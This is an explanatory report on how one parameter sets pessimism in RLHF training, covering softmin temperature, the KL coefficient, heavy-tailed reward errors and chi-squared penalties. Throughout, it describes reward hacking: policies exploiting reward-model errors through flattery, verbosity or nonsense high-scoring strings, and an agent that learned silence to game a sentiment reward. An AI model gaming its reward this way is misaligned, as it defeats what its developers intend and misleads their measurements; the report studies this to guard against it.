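# How a single parameter sets the degree of pessimism in AI training

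## What it means for one number to set pessimism

In machine learning, pessimism means valuing an option below its expected score, because the score may be wrong or one part of the option may be bad. Developers can build pessimism into AI training by penalizing a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. They can also combine several scores, giving low ones more weight, or keep only the lowest score from a group of separately trained scoring models. Other methods mark down actions that never appear in the training data, or choose at random from the better options instead of taking the top-scoring one. In each case, the developer picks one number that sets the degree of pessimism. It can range from a setting where the system uses its scores without adjustment to one where the possibility of error determines almost every choice.

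The number appears in a configuration file next to the learning rate and the batch size. Unlike those, it encodes a judgement about how badly, and in which direction, the score is likely to be wrong.

### Training against a learned score

A large language model begins as a predictor of text, and further training turns it into an assistant. Much of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. The usual fitting rule goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the rule predicts that the first is preferred with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), and fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match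 the human choices as closely as possible. The rule uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a reward model giving each response a single number has no principled measure of its own uncertainty. Fitting the model also gives the same label to a preference with 51 per cent confidence and to one with 99 per cent.

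Next comes the optimisation. The model under training, or policy, is a probability distribution over outputs. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage. They measure the departure in KL divergence: the average, over the trained policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for an output and the reference policy's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then maximises

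expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy,

where the KL coefficient β is the price per nat.

The reward is an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants. Suppose that one response in a thousand has some feature that the reward model badly overrates. Someone who samples a handful of responses will seldom see one, and the reward model's ranking of that handful will look sound. But training makes high-scoring responses more probable, and badly overrated responses are likely to score high, so training shifts probability toward the responses that the reward model overrates most. Underrated responses do less damage, since the policy produces them less often. This asymmetry is the basic case for pessimism, because errors that average to zero over all responses do not average to zero over the ones that training selects.

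Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls, and reward hacking is the exploitation of proxy errors that causes it. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. True quality is hard to measure, so experimenters often use a stronger reward model's score in its place and keep that "gold" score out of training. Hahami and colleagues recount that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this setup in 2023 and found that the proxy and gold scores diverge as training goes on. Language models tend to exploit proxy errors in mundane ways, such as flattering the user or writing more than the question needs.

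### The softmin

Now suppose that a response has several scores instead of one. They might come from several reward models, or from one judge that grades accuracy, tone and safety separately. The designer has to boil them down to a single value for training. The mean treats them all alike, and the minimum ignores everything except the worst. The softmin lies between the two:

softmin = −T log(mean of exp(−r/T)),

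where r runs over the scores and T is a positive number, the temperature. (It has nothing to do with the temperature that controls randomness when a language model produces text.) The formula flips the sign of each score, divides by T, exponentiates, averages, and then undoes the first steps with a logarithm and a factor of −T. The exponential is the part that matters. It turns low scores into large numbers, which then dominate the average.

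At high T the quantity r/T is small and exp(−r/T) is close to 1 − r/T. The average is then about 1 minus the mean score over T, its logarithm is about minus the mean score over T, and multiplying by −T returns the mean. For low T it helps to pull the lowest score out of the formula, as Hahami and colleagues do in their proof:

softmin = lowest score − T log(mean of exp(−(r − lowest score)/T)).

As T shrinks, every term in that average vanishes except those for the lowest score. If only one of the K scores is lowest, the average tends to 1/K and the softmin approaches the lowest score plus T log K, which goes to zero with T and leaves only the lowest score. The average is never below 1/K, so the softmin always lies between the lowest score and T log K above it.

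Keeping one more term in the high-T calculation gives a useful approximation:

softmin ≈ mean − variance/(2T).

The next term in the series depends on the skew of the scores and shrinks as T² grows. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the approximation is exact. The approximation also links the softmin to a simpler method, in which engineers subtract λ times the variance from the mean score, with λ equal to 1/(2T).

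The algebra allows optimism as well as pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, T log(mean of exp(r/T)), which lies between the mean and the maximum, so disagreement among the scores raises the value of a response. It follows from a standard way of treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, and they describe it as the optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness doesn't matter. Designers choose the pessimistic version because they expect the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

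### An opponent who pays by the nat

A second way of writing the softmin explains what T means. Let P be the plain weighting, which gives each of the K scores a weight of 1/K, and let Q be any other weighting of the same scores. Then

softmin = the minimum over Q of [expected score under Q + T × KL divergence of Q from P].

The softmin can be understood by imagining an opponent who wants a response to look as bad as possible. The opponent cannot change the scores but can shift weight from the high ones to the low ones. Each nat of divergence from equal weighting adds a penalty of T to the weighted average. The softmin is the lowest total, including the penalty, that the opponent can reach.

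The proof starts with the opponent's best weighting Q, which calculus shows is proportional to P × exp(−r/T). Let C be the mean of exp(−r/T) under P, so that Q = P × exp(−r/T) / C. Then log(Q/P) = −r/T − log C. Averaging this under Q and multiplying by T shows that the penalty T × KL equals minus the expected score minus T log C. Adding the expected score leaves −T log C, which is the softmin.

T expresses how hostile the designer takes the errors in the scores to be. When T is high, moving weight is heavily penalised, so the opponent leaves the scores almost as they were, and the designer is in effect treating the errors as random noise. A low T lets the opponent move weight with little penalty, which treats the errors as though someone had placed them to do harm. The amount by which the scores disagree gives a separate estimate of how large the errors are, and T sets how much of that disagreement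 the designer should expect to turn out unfavourably. A low T can make sense even without an actual enemy, because heavy optimisation already pushes a policy towards responses whose scores are too high.

T has units of reward per nat, so a value such as T = 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, T must also rise tenfold to leave the choices unchanged. The opponent can only shift weight among the existing scores, so if every reward model overrates the same response, the softmin will overrate it too, at any temperature.

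### Two answers, one switch

Suppose two answers to the same question each get three scores. Answer A scores 2, 2 and −1, and answer B scores 0.5 on all three. The mean is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is better on the mean. When the scores are reweighted, A's value depends on the temperature T, while B's stays at 0.5 at every temperature because its three scores are equal.

| T | Opponent's weight on A's −1 | A's expected score after reweighting | Charge | Softmin of A | Mean − variance/(2T) |
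|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2.16 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.91 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −9.00 |

At T = 10, the opponent raises the weight on the bad score only from a third to 0.40, and A keeps most of its lead. At about T = 2.2 (exactly 1.5/ln 2), the opponent doubles the weight to two thirds and the two answers tie, and at any lower T, B wins. At T = 0.1, the opponent puts practically all the weight on the −1, so A's value differs from its worst score only by the small charge.

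Which answer should win depends on why one reward model gave A a −1, and the six numbers don't show the reason. B is better if that model detected an invented citation that the other two missed, but A is better if it misread the formatting. The designer sets T before seeing the scores or the reasons for them, and the same value applies to every pair of answers in training.

The last column shows how far the approximation can stray. The variance of A's scores is 2, so the formula reduces to 1 − 1/T. This works well at T = 10 and puts the switch at T = 2, not far off. The agreement at T = 1 is luck, since the skew term alone would subtract another third and the later terms happen to put it back. At T = 0.1 the approximation gives −9, far below any score that A received. The cause is the normal distribution for which the formula is exact. A bell curve has no floor, so a determined opponent can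 always find something worse, whereas three actual scores stop at −1. (Some authors compute the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, and for them the figure is −14.)

Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the actual scores could justify a value below the minimum, yet they recommend the approximation as the default for small groups of reward models because, with five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent, and estimates of the distribution's finer features are also poor. This argument is fair when T is large compared with the spread of the scores, but at low T, following it means choosing a value that is certainly too low over one that is only hard to estimate.

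### Where the formula comes from

The idea of setting pessimism with one number is older than machine learning. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, circulated a series of short papers through the Cowles Commission, an economic research group. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities at all. His rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. In the notation of *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), the score is

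α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case,

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only the worst case counts, and at α = 1 only the best. Answer A gets 3α − 1 and answer B gets 0.5, so the preference switches at α = ½.

Unlike the softmin, Hurwicz's rule ignores every score between the worst and the best. An answer with scores 2, −1 and −1 ties with A, although A does at least as well on every score and better on one. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* treats this as a serious defect and fixes it by giving each rank, from worst to best, its own weight, which replaces one number with several. The softmin always ranks A higher in such a case and needs only one number.

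Hurwicz, however, looked only at the extremes because he was concerned with complete ignorance, where someone has no idea of the probabilities. Such a person should not care how finely the possibilities are divided. One condition in his argument, given in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011), a reissue of a much older text, is therefore that if every option has the same outcome under two possibilities, merging them should not change the preference. The softmin does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If a developer adds a fourth reward model that copies the first, A's scores become 2, 2, 2 and −1. The minimum stays at −1, but the softmin at T = 1 rises from 0.00 to 0.25. This happens because the softmin starts by giving every score equal weight, an assumption Hurwicz wanted to avoid.

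The formula appears in the theory of risk. Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* studies sequential decisions, where each choice affects both the immediate reward and the next situation. It maximises the certain equivalent of the total reward rather than its expected value. The certain equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker would value exactly as much as the gamble. With exponential utility −exp(−x/T), the certain equivalent is −T log of the expected value of exp(−x/T), which is the softmin with probabilities in place of equal weights. Exponential utility has constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding the same amount to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by that amount and leaves all rankings unchanged. This is convenient for reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary, provided that any shift is the same for all the scores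 being compared.

Economists later reached the same expression by studying decisions made with models that might be wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) considers a decision-maker who has an approximate model and fears that the truth is a statistical perturbation of it. The paper limits these perturbations by relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, and analyses the problem as a game between two players with opposed interests. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture that follows Hansen and Sargent's work, describes the second player as an "evil alter ego" who distorts probabilities and incurs a penalty θ for doing so, where θ is the same parameter as T.

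The two derivations give identical numbers, but the numbers can be interpreted in two ways. For Howard and Matheson, the probabilities are known and the decision-maker dislikes risk, while for Hansen and Sargent, the decision-maker does not trust the probabilities. A designer who trains with T = 1 could mean either, and no experiment on the resulting policy could show which, since the policy would be the same. The difference matters when justifying the setting, because a dislike of risk is a preference, while distrust of a reward model is a belief that evidence about the model could support or undermine.

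QuantEcon also distinguishes two ways of restraining the opponent: a penalty on each nat of distortion, which the softmin uses, and a fixed limit on the total. For any single option, a penalty can be matched to a limit, but the match differs between options. At T = 1, the opponent in the example uses 0.73 nats on answer A and none on answer B. A designer who wanted to allow the same amount of distortion for every answer would need a different T for each one.

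*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about how much weight to give each of several candidate models from the worry that the models themselves are misspecified, and considers how one might set the penalty parameter for each. For reward models, the first is doubt about which of the three to believe, and the second is doubt about whether any of them is right. A softmin over the three scores guards against only the first, because its opponent can move weight from one reward model to another but cannot add a judgement that none of them made.

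### Which way the number runs

Papers express this parameter in incompatible ways, so a value copied from one paper into another can take on the opposite meaning. A higher temperature T means less pessimism. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a method for training on several reward signals at once, uses the inverse k = 1/T, where k is called the risk coefficient, so a higher k means more pessimism. The switch from A to B happens as T falls below 2.16, which is the same as k rising above 0.46. A higher variance penalty λ also means more pessimism.

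The most confusing symbol is β. In most work on human feedback it is the KL coefficient, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Hahami and colleagues use β both for that coefficient and for what this report calls T. They set the two equal for simplicity, though they note that the two play distinct roles and need not be equal. With that choice, raising β makes training more cautious about leaving the reference policy but less cautious about disagreement in the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) writes the weight on the policy penalty as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

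The older literature is no more consistent. Some papers on exponential utility give risk aversion a positive parameter and others a negative one. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* relates the robustness parameter θ to a risk-sensitivity parameter σ by θ = −1/σ. A θ of 2 therefore corresponds to a σ of −0.5, and a more negative σ means more pessimism. Some authors attach the α in Hurwicz's index to the best case, as in the formula above, and others attach it to the worst, so an α of 0.9 can mean strong optimism or strong pessimism.

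## The KL coefficient in training from human feedback

Training from human feedback usually supplies one score per response, which leaves a softmin nothing to aggregate. The pessimism comes instead from the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the KL coefficient β sets its strength. The penalty contains no information about which scores are wrong. It rests on the idea that a reward model is most accurate on text like the text people compared to train it, which usually came from the reference policy or something close to it. The further the trained policy moves away, the less reason there is to trust the scores. (The penalty also helps to keep training stable, which is a separate reason for having it.)

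### What β does to the policy

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference policy's probability of response y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the reward model's score. In these symbols, the training objective is

average of r under π − β × average of log(π/π₀) under π.

To find the best policy, define a new distribution that reweights the reference:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

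where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*.

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

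That value is the optimistic version of the softmin, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities. As β falls, it moves from the reference policy's average score towards the best score. The penalty is therefore pessimistic only compared with training without one. It still allows limited trust in the scores, which is more than leaving the reference policy unchanged would allow.

Suppose that the reference policy produces an exploit 1 per cent of the time, that the reward model gives the exploit a 5, and that every ordinary answer gets a 0. The formula gives these results:

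| β | Exploit's share of responses | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

The policy changes abruptly as β falls. At β = 1.09, half of all responses use the exploit. A developer who tried only β = 5 and β = 0.5 would see one policy that barely differs from the reference and another that uses the exploit in almost every response.

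The table also shows that the penalty has a ceiling. A policy that always produced the exploit would be log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference, whatever score the exploit received. Once the score exceeds 4.6β, that policy does better than the reference. A rarer exploit has a higher ceiling, but the increase is only logarithmic. Each factor of ten adds 2.3 nats, so an exploit that the reference produces once in a million responses has a ceiling of 13.8 nats. At β = 1, a score of 5 gives that exploit a harmless 0.015 per cent share of responses, but a score of 13.8 would raise its share to half.

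The formula does not distinguish an exploit from a discovery. If the 1 per cent were the only correct answers to a hard question and deserved their reward of 5, a β of 5 would still limit them to 2.7 per cent.

### The adversary behind the penalty

Brekelmans and colleagues show that maximising a penalised reward is the same as playing a game against an adversary who tampers with the rewards. The formulas below use β where they write 1/β.

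The derivation starts by rewriting the penalty. Let Δ(y) be an amount by which someone might lower the score of response y, with negative values for increases. For a fixed policy, β times the KL divergence equals the largest possible value of

average of Δ under π − β × (average of exp(Δ/β) under π₀ − 1).

Calculus gives the Δ that reaches this maximum. Differentiating with respect to Δ(y) and setting the result to zero gives π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β), so

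Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

With that choice, the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference is 1, so the bracketed term is zero and only the KL penalty remains. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum, so the training objective becomes the lowest value that an adversary can force by choosing Δ. Training adjusts the policy to make this value as high as possible. The adversary lowers the score of every response that is more likely under the policy than under the reference, in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

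Brekelmans and colleagues then convert the penalty on the adversary into a constraint. The adversary may choose any Δ for which the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference is at most 1. Because the exponential grows fast, a large cut to one response's score adds a lot to this average, and the adversary has to offset it by raising other scores.

Against the optimal policy, the worst-case cut is Δ(y) = r(y) − β log Z, which leaves every response with the same score, β log Z. In the example at β = 1, the exploit's score falls from 5 to 0.91 and the ordinary answers' scores rise from 0 to 0.91. The policy can no longer gain by shifting probability between responses. Game theorists expect this indifference at an equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues find that the indifference does not hold for policies that fall short of the optimum, as any real trained model does to some extent.

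If the true reward differs from the proxy by some Δ within the budget, any policy's true average reward is at least the value of the penalised objective, even if the policy is not optimal. A larger β extends this guarantee to a wider range of errors but lowers the guaranteed value, because the penalty is larger.

The budget excludes errors that a developer would most like to cover. If the exploit is worthless and the reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly, then Δ is 5 for the exploit and 0 for everything else. At β = 1, the average of exp(Δ) is 0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99, or 2.47, well over the limit. The policy's true average is 0, below the 0.91 that the guarantee would give. No finite β fixes this, because the budget requires the cuts to average zero or less under the reference, which rules out any reward model that overrates some responses and underrates none. Because the zero point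 of a reward model is arbitrary, one can shift the true scores until they meet the budget, but here the shifted guarantee is only for an average of 0, which the reference policy achieves anyway.

If the exploit does harm and its true value is −10, the policy at β = 1 averages −6, compared with −0.1 for the reference policy. The game therefore shows which errors a given β protects against. We can't determine from the mathematics whether real reward models make errors of that kind.

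### When the errors have heavy tails

Since the budget is an average of exponentials, rare but very large errors can exhaust it at any β. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask whether keeping the KL divergence small also keeps the damage small. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above x falls as x grows. The tail is heavy if that probability eventually stays above exp(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

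If scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, a new policy can reach any average score with as little KL divergence as one likes. To do so, it raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t from P to c/t and scales down the probabilities of all other responses. The responses above t then contribute at least c to the average, and the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P). With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so as t rises the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the contribution stays at or above c, which can be any number.

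Suppose scores follow a power law in which the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10. With t at 1,000, the policy raises the frequency of scores above t from one in a billion responses to one in a hundred, which lifts the average score by 15 and adds 0.15 nats of KL divergence. With t at a million, the policy gets the same gain of 15 by producing such scores only once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. For an exponential tail, where the probability is exp(−t), the divergence instead approaches c nats as t grows. Each unit of reward then adds about one nat, so the penalty set by β does not vanish.

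In the formula for the optimum, a heavy tail makes Z infinite at every β, so there is no best policy, however large β is.

A policy of this kind is nearly always indistinguishable from the reference, so its utility is no better than the reference's despite its huge reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the optimal policy's true utility grow without bound.

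The independence of error and utility matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where utility follows a bell curve and the error is large for mediocre responses (utility between −1 and 1) and zero for all others. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of utility. Still, the highest totals of utility plus error come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting harder never raises utility above the mediocre range.

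The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to both grow. They worry more about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. Under a fixed cap, a policy that already gets most of its reward from rare hacks can make those hacks more extreme and stay under the cap by giving up quality elsewhere.

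To see which case applies in practice, they measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama responses. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. An automated search found some high-scoring strings, but they were too improbable to be useful to a policy. Producing the best of them 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

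So the reward models they tested don't seem to have the property that makes a KL penalty fail completely. This is puzzling because Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw overoptimization in reward models of the same general type. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility aren't independent in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

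Their search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and newer work has searched other parts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, used an attack that trains a small model to output token sequences and feeds them to a reward model with 8 billion parameters, without the prompt. The sequences can decode to nonsense and still score well. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the reward distribution developed a much fatter upper tail than a normal distribution. The target reward kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Evidently, a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on ordinary text but have a fatter tail when training exploits the model's weaknesses. The setup was artificial, though, since no developer would omit the prompt.

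Zhang and colleagues also made tails heavy on purpose. They raised the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the altered scores. The alteration preserves the reward model's ranking of any two responses. With β = 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed in the altered runs. The result fits the theory, but the alteration also changes the scale. A score of 3 becomes 6,561 at the 8th power, and a β of 1 is close to no penalty against rewards of that size. The experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse a β suited to the new scale would have prevented.

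### When the reference policy is itself a guess

The discussion so far has assumed that staying close to the reference policy is safe. But a language model before reinforcement learning only predicts what people would write. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this undermines the penalty in a different way, one that doesn't depend on heavy tails.

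A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator trained on a trusted person's behaviour, yet have an infinite divergence from that person. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't quite rule it out, and the policy under training matches the imitator exactly. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is small, but the policy's divergence from the person is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never would. Safety depends on the policy's divergence from the person, but training an imitator makes a different quantity small, the person's divergence from the imitator.

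The main theorem shows that this problem is worse for a capable agent. Cohen and colleagues consider an idealised imitator that uses Bayesian prediction over all computable hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits as a program. For any hypothesis, they build a variant that acts identically until some event E happens and from then on pursues near-maximal reward. The variant needs extra code to recognise E, represent the reward and search for a good plan. If this adds D bits, the variant's prior weight is at least 2^(−D) times the original's.

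If E has never happened, the variant and the original have made the same predictions about everything in the training data, so that data cannot lower the variant's weight relative to the original's. When E does happen, the imitator still gives at least 2^(−D) of its total weight to pursuing near-maximal reward. An agent can then adopt that behaviour with a total divergence of about D bits, however long it continues.

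For a given β, the total penalty for the switch stays fixed, while the reward from it can keep accumulating over a long task. A coefficient that deters an exploit in a single answer may therefore be much too small for an agent that acts for days. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are missing from even enormous datasets.

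No one can build the idealised imitator, so the researchers tested parts of the argument on a language model. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, played a student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and the reference policy was Mixtral playing the teacher. The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a workable value. Weak penalties had too little effect once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, and penalties strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore switched to a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

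With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The agent used much of its 20 nats early on to establish the silence, then needed almost none to maintain it. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

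A KL limit of 10 nats allows the agent to routinely do something that the reference would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from real human teachers than it did from Mixtral. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, the agent was silent at least as often, even though the divergence per token fell. The total divergence over a conversation is what matters, because behaviour can change completely while the divergence per token stays low.

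The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test the proof's link between simplicity and reward because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for reasons other than its high reward. The experiment also had few runs, three with the larger limit and four with the smaller, and they discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

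They don't recommend abandoning KL divergence. The alternative they analyse is a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. It does worse even with a perfect reference, because it lets only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely. Limiting KL divergence at least guarantees that actions that are impossible under the reference stay impossible.

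The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely the person is to do something, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to stopping and asking for help. The agent should need help less often as it learns.

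The proposal has its own pessimism setting, a threshold for which hypotheses count as plausible. Lowering it admits more hypotheses, so the guarantee is more likely to hold but the imitator asks for help more often. No one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it in experiments. They mention a group of separately trained models as a possible approximation, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible.

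### Steeper penalties

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and this slow growth causes both the low ceiling in the exploit example and the failure under heavy tails. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, averaging π/π₀ under the trained policy and subtracting 1. In the power-law example, as the hacks became rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 100 million.

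A short calculation shows why this kind of growth is the right one. Moving from the reference policy π₀ to a policy π changes the average of any quantity by the average, under π₀, of (π/π₀ − 1) times the quantity's deviation from its mean under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most the quantity's standard deviation under π₀ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting the divergence therefore limits how far the average score can rise, even if the score has a heavy tail, as long as its variance under π₀ is finite.

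If the penalty in the earlier example is β times half the chi-squared divergence (which matches KL divergence for small departures), the exploit's optimal share is 0.01 + 0.0495/β. At β = 1 the exploit gets 6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under the KL penalty, and at β = 0.5 it gets 11 per cent, compared with 99.6. As β falls further, the share rises steadily and reaches 100 per cent at β = 0.05. The steeper penalty makes a poor choice of β less disastrous, but β must still be chosen, and the penalty holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit.

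In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on this idea but keep a small KL term for technical reasons. If scores span a range R, the optimum under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before training. Their mixed penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the KL penalty and the mixed one with a case where the data are too thin. The reference policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and one worth 0, are so rare that the comparison data may include neither, and the fitted reward model may then confuse the two. With 100 comparisons and β = 0.1, their formulas imply that the policy gives the wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time under a KL penalty and 3 per cent under the mixed one.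 The KL policy's true average reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255, while the mixed penalty reaches 0.47. Raising β to 0.2 would bring the KL policy to 0.42. The advantage they prove for the mixed penalty applies as data accumulate, when even the best β for a KL penalty closes the remaining gap far more slowly.

They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to human comparisons without a reward model. DPO uses the formula for the KL optimum to compute a score from the policy's own probabilities. The task was summarising online posts with a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

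| β | Passes over the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, shown in the top row, the two methods perform equally well. The chi-squared method does better when β is too low or training runs too long. That is useful to someone who doesn't know the right β, and according to the paper no one does, because the best value depends on quantities that can't be determined from the data.

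Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closer to deriving a value. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of the reference policy, and they write down how strong the penalty has to be for a given correlation ρ. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence. So

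ρ × true gain ≥ proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared divergence).

In the original units, the penalty coefficient is σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. If the right-hand side is positive after training, the true reward must have gone up.

This formula gives the coefficient a meaning that β lacks in the KL objective, since one could estimate ρ by having people carefully grade a sample of the reference policy's responses. The required coefficient falls slowly as the reward model improves. It is still 0.44σ at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.14σ at 0.99. The bound doesn't guarantee that its right-hand side can be positive. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients rather than using the formula's value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

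Their results for language models are modest. The reference policy scored a true reward of 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each, the KL penalty reached a median of 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, so nearly all of the benefit came from having a penalty of some kind. The gap between the two penalties may be noise, since the KL runs varied by 0.27 between random seeds.

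Changing what the penalty compares had a larger effect. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on the choice of action earned a reward of −73,400 there, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on the situations the policy reaches and the actions it takes in them earned −48,900, and the chi-squared version earned −47,600. The two comparisons are the same for a single reply to a prompt, but they differ when a model acts over many steps.

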